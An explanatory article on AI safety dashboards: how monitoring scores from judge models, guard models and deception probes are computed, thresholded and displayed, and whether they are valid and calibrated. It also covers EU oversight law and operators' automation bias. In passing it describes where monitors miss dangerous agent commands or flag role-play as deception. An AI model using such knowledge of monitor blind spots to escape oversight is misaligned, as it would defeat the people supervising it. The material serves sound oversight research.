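# AI safety dashboards: whether the displayed scores are valid and how they affect human oversight

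## What is an AI safety dashboard, and who acts on it?

An AI safety dashboard is a screen that summarises the state of a running AI system for someone who may have to act on it. Software computes a numerical score from the system's inputs, outputs or internal activity, and the dashboard shows it as a colour, gauge, grade or alert. A label beside the score, such as "deception risk", describes what it represents. The operator is whoever watches the system and can stop it, correct it or refer the matter to someone else. Technology companies use these dashboards to monitor chatbots and software-writing agents, while hospitals, employers and public agencies use similar screens with diagnostic and ranking software.

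A dashboard can fail because its score does not measure what it is labeled as measuring, or because people make bad decisions even when the score is accurate. Researchers have run few experiments on people who operate AI safety dashboards, so much of the relevant evidence comes from medicine, aviation, industrial control, courts and weather forecasting, and from studies of people supervising AI agents. Some of this evidence applies to these dashboards better than the rest.

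### One command, from score to decision

Watcher, a product of the AI safety company Apollo Research, is a good first example because its documentation is unusually clear about what its scores leave out. It monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's machine. Suppose an agent that is fixing a failing test proposes a command that would clear a shared database. According to Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review*, the agent pauses while the command goes through a series of checks, fastest first. Fixed settings and pattern-matching rules can decide the outcome without a score. If they don't, a small, cheap language model (the "triage" stage) scores the command and either approves it or passes it to a second, more thorough model, which scores it from 1 to 10. Watcher blocks the command if this second score is at or above the "deny"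 threshold, asks the developer if it is lower but still at or above the "flag" threshold, and otherwise lets the command run.

For commands of this kind, Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* gives 6 as the default score at which Watcher prompts the developer. If the database command scores 6, the developer sees the score and an explanation, and can approve the command, refuse it or have the agent revise it. If it scores 5, the developer sees no prompt. The second model also received information that the prompt doesn't show, including the triage model's assessment and recent human decisions in the same session. The developer therefore can't easily tell how much of a 6 comes from the command and how much from that history.

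A security analyst at the company may later look for the same command on the web dashboard described in Apollo Research's *Analyzer*. The dashboard labels scores of 1–3 Low, 4–6 Medium, 7–8 High and 9–10 Critical. The database command is Medium, as is a command that scored 4 and ran without anyone's approval. By default, the list shows only High and Critical commands, so the database command that interrupted the developer does not appear until someone changes the filter. The session has no severity band either, because Watcher schedules the deeper review that assigns one only if the second model scored a command in the session at 7 or more. According to the documentation, a missing band does not mean that anyone judged the session low risk. The analyst can request a review manually or open the transcript, but an analyst without permission to read the transcript can't see the evidence behind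 the finding.

The summary figures at the top of the page leave out more information. The count of commands that Watcher "auto-approved" includes those that the settings let through ungraded. Commands that ran because grading failed are in neither the approved group nor the group that needed a decision. The dashboard draws those two groups at different scales, since a working deployment approves thousands of commands for each one it stops. An all-clear can appear when rules made every decision and no model scored anything. If triage scored a command 7 but approved it without the second model, the screen shows a 3, on the reasoning that triage approves only commands safe enough to skip that model.

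Most of these choices are defensible individually, and Apollo explains them in the manual, but an operator in a hurry sees only the screen. The product documentation doesn't show how security teams read that screen in practice.

### Where the scores come from

Watcher's scores come from a judge, a general-purpose language model that grades transcripts according to written instructions. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents in a similar way. IT Brief Australia reports that the company's monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the agents' actions and internal reasoning within 30 minutes of an interaction's end, assigns a category and a severity, and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI says the monitor escalated about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months and none at the highest severity. Companies can easily adapt such judges by changing their instructions, so the same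 score may mean different things at different companies.

A guard model classifies another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, describes such classifiers as standard for the most advanced systems, but they add delay and computation. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property such as harmful intent from the model's internal activity, avoids much of both. Because it reuses computation the model has already done, it can score every token (a word or piece of a word) while the answer is still being written. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents this as the advantage of probes for stopping a model partway through an answer that gives harmful help with hacking. However, a probe's score is harder to check than a guard model's classification,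 which anyone can compare with the text, because the score refers to a pattern of activity that nobody can read directly.

Some systems report a confidence level for their output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that estimates the probability of bleeding in the brain from head scans. Dashboards also show aggregate statistics: how many people used the system, how many sessions raised an alert, and whether the incoming data or the system's performance has drifted since launch.

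Any of these scores can be named after something that is hard to measure. Apollo Research's *Introducing Watcher for AI Oversight*, for example, lists "deception" among more than twenty kinds of failure that the product detects. Deception is a construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and a score can only stand in for it. The case for reading a score as a measure of deception, called the score's construct validity, needs its own evidence.

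### Who watches

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person can halt or correct a single output. In systemic oversight, developers look at many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces law and contracts. The same score may reach all of these people, who need different things from it.

A reviewer of flagged conversations sees only what the software has picked out. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that content moderators often have seconds to judge each item. A person supervising an AI agent, like the developer at Watcher's prompt, can inspect the work directly and stop it, but also wants the task finished.

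Clinicians and caseworkers use a score as one input when they make decisions about people. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in hiring. Software extracts facts from a CV, converts them into a numerical representation, scores the match with the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then decides from the resulting shortlist, which leaves out any applicant the software ranked too low. If an outside company owns the scoring model, the employer may also lack the technical information needed to oversee it.

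A compliance officer mostly works from totals and grades. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a dashboard for this kind of work that grades AI models on test results relevant to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It summarises tests and does not monitor a live system, but its grades are open to the same problems of interpretation. After 21 people had explored it freely, 20 agreed that they understood what the displayed score represented, but only 12 agreed that the dashboard made clear that one aggregate score is not enough to call an organisation "safe". Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked how they actually interpreted a grade.

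### How often the alerts are right

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* states that the product catches 93% of high-severity failures, with under 1% false positives on harmless commands. The company measured both figures on a synthetic dataset. The share of an operator's alerts that would be false also depends on how many commands are dangerous. Suppose agents issue 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and the false-positive rate is exactly 1%.

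| | Truly dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 93 | 999 | 1,092 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 98,901 | 98,908 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are problematic (100 in 100,000, or 0.1%). Sensitivity is the share of problematic cases that the software flags (93 of 100). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (999 of 99,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are problematic (93 of 1,092, or 8.5%), so about eleven of every twelve alerts would be false.

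Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, matters to the person answering them, but it can't be calculated from the maker's two percentages alone. If dangerous commands were ten times as common, precision would rise to about 48% with the same software. It would also reach about 48% if the base rate stayed the same and the false-positive rate were 0.1%, which is also consistent with "under 1%". Lowering the threshold would catch some of the seven missed commands but cause more false alarms.

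Calibration applies only to scores meant as probabilities. If a well-calibrated system scores 200 cases at 0.8, about 160 of them should turn out to be real. Many displayed scores are not probabilities. Watcher's session grades, for instance, depend partly on how much damage an action could do, so the same action may score lower in a sandbox with fake data than on a live system, and a grade of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% probability.

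Automation bias and alarm fatigue among operators matter as much as these rates. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond to alerts more slowly, less often or less carefully after many of them needed no action. In the example, the 999 false alarms can cause alarm fatigue, and an operator who trusts the screen would miss the seven dangerous commands that raised no alert.

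### What practitioners say is missing

In the broadest survey of how organisations monitor AI after release, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. Their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), draws on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed and whether anyone had assessed them. Another said that measuring and recording the uncertainty in monitoring was extremely important but "in fact, ignored". Others did not know what was supposed to happen after a monitor found an anomaly.

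Participants also lacked ground truth, meaning reliable answers about which cases were really problematic. A company can fill in the top row of the table above by checking its alerts. To fill in the second row, somebody has to examine a good sample of the 98,908 commands that raised no alert. Dangerous commands are so rare among these (seven, in the example) that even a large sample may contain none. Until someone examines such a sample, the company does not know its sensitivity.

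Human factors, such as how people interact with a system and interpret it, made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues see this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected these factors. All of this evidence is testimony, and the workshop quotations are anonymous and come from notes. They are good evidence of what people in the field find lacking, but they cannot show how often a monitor misleads anyone.

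### What the law asks of the display

In the European Union, the quality of these dashboards is becoming a legal matter. The AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design such systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which in the article means over-relying on the AI system's own output, but operators can over-rely on a monitor's all-clear in the same way. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these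 systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

It is unclear what would count as compliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), criticises the law for focusing on providers' duty to make people aware of automation bias, when a system's design and the setting in which it is used also cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement that oversight be "effective". For example, an inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to establish whether the operator would press it at the right moment.

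National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

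The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned in September 2025 that adding a human to an automated process does not by itself improve outcomes, and should not be used to shift blame for the system's decisions. Drawing on earlier research, it holds that oversight works only if operators have the means to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, the freedom to overrule it and intentions that fit the role. Its cases come mostly from public services, medicine and transport. Few involve an actual safety dashboard, but the operators are in a similar position to dashboard users. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each would get. Advisers had the formal authority to change a category, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do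 so, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to check. In some offices managers discouraged or forbade changes, a problem that redesigning the screen would not have solved.

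## What would show that a score measures what its label says?

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant, and a probe gives each of the assistant's messages a score from 0 to 100. A dashboard tile shows the score and turns red at 80. An operator who sees "Deception risk 82" will probably conclude that the assistant is trying to mislead someone. Psychologists have studied how to justify such conclusions since the 1950s, because tests of anxiety or intelligence also assign numbers to things nobody can observe. This section relies mostly on their theory and on examples from courts, hospitals and schools. This evidence shows what a company would need to find out about its deception score, but not how well any existing score would do.

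### Scores without an answer key

Some scores are easy to check. If a score predicts whether a command will delete a database, engineers can run a few thousand commands on a copy and see which ones delete it. Psychologists call an outcome used to check a score in this way a criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test when no available criterion is fully adequate.

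In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) That correlation is all someone needs to predict sweating, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as academic ambition. If the test also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

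Cronbach and Meehl warn that human judgement, the obvious substitute for a criterion, may be no more valid than the test. They describe a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting the dots in a test figure might be just as good a sign of rigidity. Similarly, people who review AI transcripts can often tell that a statement is false, but not whether the assistant had information showing that it was. If the probe and a reviewer disagree, either could therefore be wrong.

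Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of expected relationships that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. For deception, one might expect an assistant to mislead users more often when telling the truth would lose it a reward, and less often when users can easily check. Testing whether a score measures deception requires expectations like these, and people have to share them. If a vendor counts only false statements as deception and its customer also counts withheld facts, the customer may reject the score on the same evidence that satisfies the vendor.

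### From the word "deception" to the number 82

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences to generative AI. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, such as classifiers, labelling instructions and scoring rules. The measurements are the numbers themselves. Mistakes can enter at each step between levels.

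The background concept of deception covers lies, misleading omissions, bluffs in a card game and much else. Suppose the company defines deception as telling a user something false when the conversation contained the correct information and the user is likely to rely on the answer. This definition leaves out true statements chosen to mislead. A looser definition, "the assistant says something false", would include fiction and honest mistakes. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) calls the first error construct underrepresentation, meaning that a measure is too narrow. The opposite error is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a mathematics test penalises poor readers. Messick holds that every assessment has some of both.

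The company then has to turn its definition into a measurement. It pays reviewers to label transcripts, trains the probe on their labels and combines the probe's readings for each token into one score per message. If the reviewers don't check what information the assistant had, they will label falsehoods, and the probe will learn to detect falsehoods. If the score is the highest reading on any token, a long message is also more likely to score high than an equally honest short one.

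Even a good instrument can produce a bad measurement. For example, the software might cut off the start of a long conversation, where the user asked for a story about a con artist. Users might write in languages missing from the labelled transcripts.

Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, which give broad definitions and leave paid annotators to decide, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues want the definition written down separately, partly because people who can't assess a classifier can still object to a definition. In their example of text that demeans social groups, people with disabilities might point out that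 the definition omits the habit of calling them "inspirational". If the maker of the deception tile never wrote a definition, customers can't object in this way.

### Kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, collect methods for testing a measure from political science, education and psychology, and apply them to software that scores people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) uses the same framework to examine language models as judges, the kind of model that produces Watcher's scores. Jacobs and Wallach begin with face validity, which is whether the scores look plausible. They treat it as a minimum requirement that proves little on its own.

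**Reliability** is whether a score stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. If the message that scored 82 gets 45 on a second run, neither score is reliable enough to act on. When several judges score the same material, researchers can measure how far they agree beyond chance. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found no measure of this agreement in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. The sample was chosen to cover the main ways that evaluations fail.

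Even high agreement would not have shown that the scores were valid. Caban points out that judges can agree perfectly about distorted material, such as an agent's conversations with simulated users who don't behave like real ones. Similarly, a probe that reacts to role-play can give the same misleading score every time.

**Content evidence** concerns whether the score covers the whole construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Even a perfectly calibrated version would measure only the chance of arrest, because calibration shows only that a score agrees with the recorded outcome. Other evidence must show that this outcome represents the construct.

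Jacobs and Wallach describe software that some US health systems use to choose patients for extra support. It predicts the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that cost reflects need. But people with poor access to care cost less at the same level of need. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. The software could have predicted costs very well and still had this problem. Similarly, a deception score calibrated to reviewers' labels predicts how a reviewer would label a response, which may not match whether the model was deceptive.

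**Convergent evidence** is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement gives a false sense of security if nobody has properly validated the other measures. A second program that relied on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS, and two deception judges with similar instructions may agree because they miss the same things. Agreement between the probe and an investigator who checked which files the assistant had read would be more informative, since their methods have less in common.

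**Predictive evidence** shows that a score forecasts outcomes its makers did not use to build it. If a deception score measures deception, later audits should find more concealed errors in high-scoring conversations than in low-scoring ones. This differs from the usual test in machine learning, which checks whether a model can predict more labels of the kind it was trained on.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence than waiting to see how scores change. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of personality tests taken under different instructions, such as to tell the truth or to impress an employer. The company could instruct its assistant to answer a question honestly, then to lie, then to put the honest answer into a scene from a play. The score should rise only for the lie. If it doesn't rise, the score may not measure deception, the company may have been wrong to expect lying on request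 to resemble other deception, or the assistant may have ignored the instruction. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to revise their theory after such a result, but only if they test the revised theory on new data.

### A score that also detects role-play

**Discriminant evidence** shows that a score does not mainly track something else. Suppose the company tests its deception score on labelled messages and finds a correlation of 0.70 with lying and 0.65 with role-play. These figures, like the others about the tile, are invented.

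Cronbach and Meehl show how to interpret such a pair of correlations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in the test scores does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower limit for the share that does reflect creativity, and 84% is the upper limit.

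For the deception score, the squares are 0.49 for lying and 0.42 for role-play. If the score is perfectly repeatable and role-play is independent of lying, roughly 49% to 58% of the score's variation reflects lying, and at least 42% is irrelevant. A sales brochure that reported only the 0.70 for lying would be accurate but would omit the score's relationship with role-play, which is the main thing a customer needs to know.

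The assumption that the lying and role-play labels are independent may be wrong. If the company produced most of its test lies by telling a model to play a dishonest character, the two labels would tend to occur together, and some of the score's correlation with role-play could come from lying. For lying to explain all of it, the labels would have to correlate at about 0.93 (0.65 divided by 0.70). A test set with such a strong correlation could hardly separate lying from role-play, so the company would need to add lies told out of character and harmless fiction.

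### Why validity belongs to a use

How much the role-play problem matters depends on where the company uses the score. Suppose a score threshold of 80 flags 80% of lies, 60% of role-play messages and 1% of all other messages. Suppose also that two products each produce 10,000 messages.

| | Coding assistant | Story-writing app |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lies flagged | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Role-play messages flagged | 6 of 10 | 1,200 of 2,000 |
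| Other messages flagged | 99 of 9,940 | 80 of 7,950 |
| Share of flagged messages that are lies | 28% | 3% |

Both columns have the same probe, threshold and number of lies, yet a red tile means something quite different to the two operators. This is why Messick treats validity as a property of what scores mean, which depends on the setting as well as the test. Cronbach and Meehl had earlier written, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Wallach and colleagues conclude that anyone who moves an instrument to a new context has to examine its validity again.

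Messick also rejected the older practice of treating content, criterion and construct validity as separate and interchangeable. Messick treated validity as one overall judgement about whether evidence and reasoning support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. The wording of the label is part of this because it can imply a value judgement. For example, labelling a score "deception" rather than "unsupported statement" suggests blame.

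Messick's unified view includes the consequences of using a score, but bad consequences count against its validity only if they result from a flaw in the measurement. If operators suspend novelists' accounts because the probe reacts to fiction, that counts against the score. But if the score correctly identifies deception and the company responds too harshly, the problem is the company's policy.

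Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this uses one name for two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. A company that displays a deception score needs both, whichever terminology it prefers, but separating them makes it harder to present evidence that a score of 82 indicates deception as if it also showed that operators should stop a conversation at 82.

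### Four claims behind one tile

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as an argument with several steps, each of which needs support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. An operator who intervenes because of a dashboard score relies on a claim at each step.

| What the operator takes for granted | Kane's term | Evidence needed |
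|---|---|---|
| The software computed the score properly | Scoring | Logs showing that the probe read the whole conversation; nearly the same score on a second run; a check that the code combines the readings as documented |
| The score holds for other inputs of the same kind | Generalisation | Similar scores for reworded versions of a message; a test set with a representative range of topics, lengths and languages |
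| The score tracks deception outside the test set | Extrapolation | Agreement with independent investigations of live conversations; low scores for live fiction and honest mistakes |
| A score of 82 justifies intervening | Implications | A comparison of what happens when operators do and do not intervene at this level, including the cost of needless interruptions |

Strong evidence for one claim can't make up for missing evidence for another. Caban suggests that losses of validity compound along a chain of claims. If an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal at one stage, 80% at the next and 75% at the last, it keeps at most 42% overall. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, not a proved theorem. Nobody has measured these percentages for a deception score.

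*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumption. For the tile, that is probably the assumption that the score tracks deception outside the test set. Other assumptions are easier to check, because engineers can verify the computation in an afternoon and try thousands of reworded test messages. But if the test set consists of lies that the company asked a model to tell, it may contain few examples of the deception the operator is worried about.

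Whether a score of 82 justifies intervening also depends on how much harm an intervention would prevent and how much harm a needless one would cause. Intervening makes sense if the probability of deception times the harm prevented exceeds the probability that nothing is wrong times the harm caused. If 82 meant an 82% probability of deception, the harm prevented would have to be more than about 0.22 times the harm caused. On the story-writing app, where 3% of flagged messages are lies, it would have to be more than about 32 times the harm caused. The operator there might reasonably respond to a red tile by reading the transcript, but not by suspending the account.

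### Records kept for compliance and debugging

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that data collected for monitoring, compliance or debugging does not automatically support other claims about a system. Somebody first has to validate the connection between the records and the claim. A company's existing logs, incident reports and closed alerts may therefore not be the evidence it needs.

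Lin and colleagues' main case is self-driving cars. Under California's older reporting rules, companies testing these cars on public roads reported their mileage and their "disengagements", the occasions when the automated system stopped driving. The state presents the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a comparison between companies. Since companies choose different routes and conditions, a low disengagement rate may partly reflect easy roads. Some federal crash reports are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and the counts don't adjust for how far the cars drove. They regard a study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo cars as stronger evidence, because it relates crashes to distance and compares them with human driving. But its conclusions depend on how well the human comparison matches the places and conditions in which the cars drove.

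Lin and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch between records and claims, and all of them could affect the deception tile. For example, the company might report that confirmed deception incidents fell from nine to three between two quarters. There is an exposure mismatch if the number of messages also fell, from 1,000,000 to 200,000, because the rate then rose from 9 to 15 per million. There is a construct mismatch if "confirmed incident" means an alert that a reviewer agreed with, because the count then leaves out lies that scored below 80. There is a domain mismatch if the company's customers changed between the quarters, and a capture mismatch if the rules for recording incidents changed.

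Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract". The evaluator starts from the claim, then specifies the outcome, the number of opportunities for it to occur, the conditions covered, how the data were produced and who controls access to them. Control is particularly difficult because the company running a system usually has the best data about it and also a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for openness about methods and, where feasible, independent replication. They don't want to exclude such companies, because doing so would often make a rigorous evaluation impossible.

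This is a position paper with no new measurements. It deals mainly with comparisons between systems, and Lin and colleagues say more study is needed on how well their proposal transfers beyond driving. But the problems of construct and exposure also arise when a company makes a safety claim about a single system, so the warning seems reasonable there too. Companies still have reason to keep logs, which Lin and colleagues consider valuable for detecting and fixing failures.

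### When a crude score is good enough

Collecting all this evidence could take years, and operators have to watch their systems now. Early fuel gauges showed drivers only roughly how much fuel was left, but that was better than nothing. A deception score arguably shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

The history of the thermometer, as Cronbach and Meehl tell it, supports this objection. People first judged temperature by touch. Mercury's expansion roughly matched what they felt, and observers who used it agreed well with one another. They also found regularities, such as nearly constant melting points for samples of the same material. Eventually a theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. They could not have made this progress if they had insisted on a perfect criterion before using thermometers.

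Wallach and colleagues have heard a similar objection in conversation, that current AI evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer sufficient now that companies use these systems in more and more real settings. That is a good reason to want better instruments, but it doesn't help an operator who has only a crude one. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, which is more useful to such an operator, nobody should base a final decision on a test until there is evidence that it measures what its label says. Until then, the test can at best provide suggestions for other evidence to confirm.

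A driver who knows the fuel gauge is unreliable can follow this rule by checking the tank with a dipstick or working out how far the car has gone since the last fill. An operator can use the deception tile in the same way if the company has explained that the score is experimental and the operator can open the transcript and the assistant's files. The score then helps the operator decide what to read first, but a low score doesn't show that a conversation was honest.

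The comparison fails if the operator lacks the permission or time to check, if software automatically blocks messages based on the score, or if the tile shows 82 with no sign that the number is rough. An operator also may never learn about a deception that the score missed, and so could rely on a useless score for years, whereas a driver who trusts a bad gauge soon runs out of fuel.

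## Do the scores now in use measure what their labels say?

Researchers have run many of the tests described above on guard models and deception probes, and a few on judge models. The results are direct evidence about the kinds of scores that AI safety dashboards display, but most come from prepared test sets and small models that anyone can download. They therefore show more about how such scores can fail than about how often they fail in a running product.

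### Guard models and the meaning of "90% confident"

A guard model usually gives its verdict as one word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software takes the probabilities that the model assigned to these two words, rescales them so that they add up to 1, and reports the larger one as the model's confidence. The usual check on this number is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of all verdicts:

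Expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 verdicts and three bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–70% | 150 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 70–90% | 250 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.042 |
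| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.067 |

The calibration error is 0.067, meaning confidence is off by about seven percentage points on average. A confident "safe" and a confident "unsafe" fall into the same bin, so the figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes.

The model with the lowest calibration error can still miss the most harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models acting as moderators, along with four dedicated guard models, on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks (standard test sets). Roughly half of the items were harmful. Among the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, calibration error ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo had the lowest error but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other model in the study. Llama wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items.

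Llama's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. It labeled nearly everything "unsafe" with high confidence, so it was usually right about harmful items and wrong about harmless ones. An operator could rely on the lower figure only by already knowing which messages were harmful.

All the general-purpose models were overconfident, but a simple correction cut calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. Software converts each confidence to log-odds and divides it by a single number, called the temperature, which engineers choose using a held-out sample. The best temperature was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama. At 9.0, a displayed confidence of 98% becomes 61%. The correction does not change any verdicts, so Llama would still flag 85% of harmless items. A company that turns a tile red at 80% would also have to choose a new threshold, since far fewer scores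 would reach the old one.

The corrected scores would also be wrong on most real traffic, because half of Hu's items were harmful. Suppose 80% of the items with a corrected harm score of 0.8 in such a test set are harmful, and a company uses the model on traffic where 1% of messages are harmful. If harmful and harmless messages each get the same spread of scores as in the test set, only about 4% of the messages that score 0.8 will be harmful. A company that wants to display a probability therefore has to calibrate the score on a sample of its own traffic.

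Scores that are poor probabilities can still be useful for deciding what people should read. When Hu assumed that human reviewers would take the half of the items on which a model was least confident, the error rate on the other half fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but was still 25% for OLMo. Changing the temperature doesn't affect which items reviewers get, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

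The dedicated guard models were better calibrated, with an average error of 0.13 against 0.205 for the general-purpose models on benchmarks with no documented overlap with the guards' training data. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so its "safe" result is much narrower than the word implies. Messick called this error construct underrepresentation.

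### Confident mistakes

A guard model may be good at separating harmful text from harmless text and still assign high confidence to its wrong answers. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared twelve existing guard models with their own, LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was best at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones, but its calibration error was 0.138, against 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, and it made substantially more mistakes at above 90% confidence. These mistakes are particularly bad on a dashboard because they look the same as the alerts and all-clears that an operator has most reason to trust.

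Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a message, then compares how well it can fill them in when the message is assumed to be safe and when it is assumed to be unsafe. Lek and colleagues argue that this makes the score depend on the whole text, whereas a model trained to produce a one-word verdict can learn to react to a few suspicious phrases. Several of their tests support the claim about suspicious phrases. WildGuard, another strong classifier, wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, compared with 12% for LLaDA-Guard.

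One revealing test concerns "unsafe response", a label that many dashboards could carry. Guard models classified 250 safe responses, each paired first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Because the response was the same both times, its classification should have been too.

| Guard model | Rise in "unsafe" verdicts when only the prompt changed (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 |
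| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the score labelled as a judgement of the response therefore depends partly on the prompt. An operator could see a red tile when the assistant has properly refused a dangerous request. NemoGuard and ShieldGemma avoid this problem by using separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which doesn't require a new kind of model. Lek and colleagues have an interest in finding flaws in rival models, but their test is simple enough for any customer to repeat.

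In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve datasets and found that the models were overconfident. For several models, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The lowest average calibration error for any model was 0.144 on prompts and 0.114 on responses. On prompts written to get around safety measures, WildGuard classified very well but had a calibration error of 0.349.

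Liu and colleagues also found that calibration depended on which chatbot had written the response. The original Llama Guard had a calibration error of 0.105 on responses from Llama 2 and 0.494 on those from Solar. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore change what its guard model's scores mean, even if it keeps the same guard model. The 2024 figures come from older models and different test sets, so they can't show whether calibration has improved since.

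### How a deception probe gets its score

Nobody can label a large set of real AI deceptions, so researchers train probes on substitutes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common method. A researcher tells a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then feeds it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", as if it were the model's own reply. The researcher repeats this with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The reply is the same in both cases, so any difference in the model's internal activity comes from the instruction.

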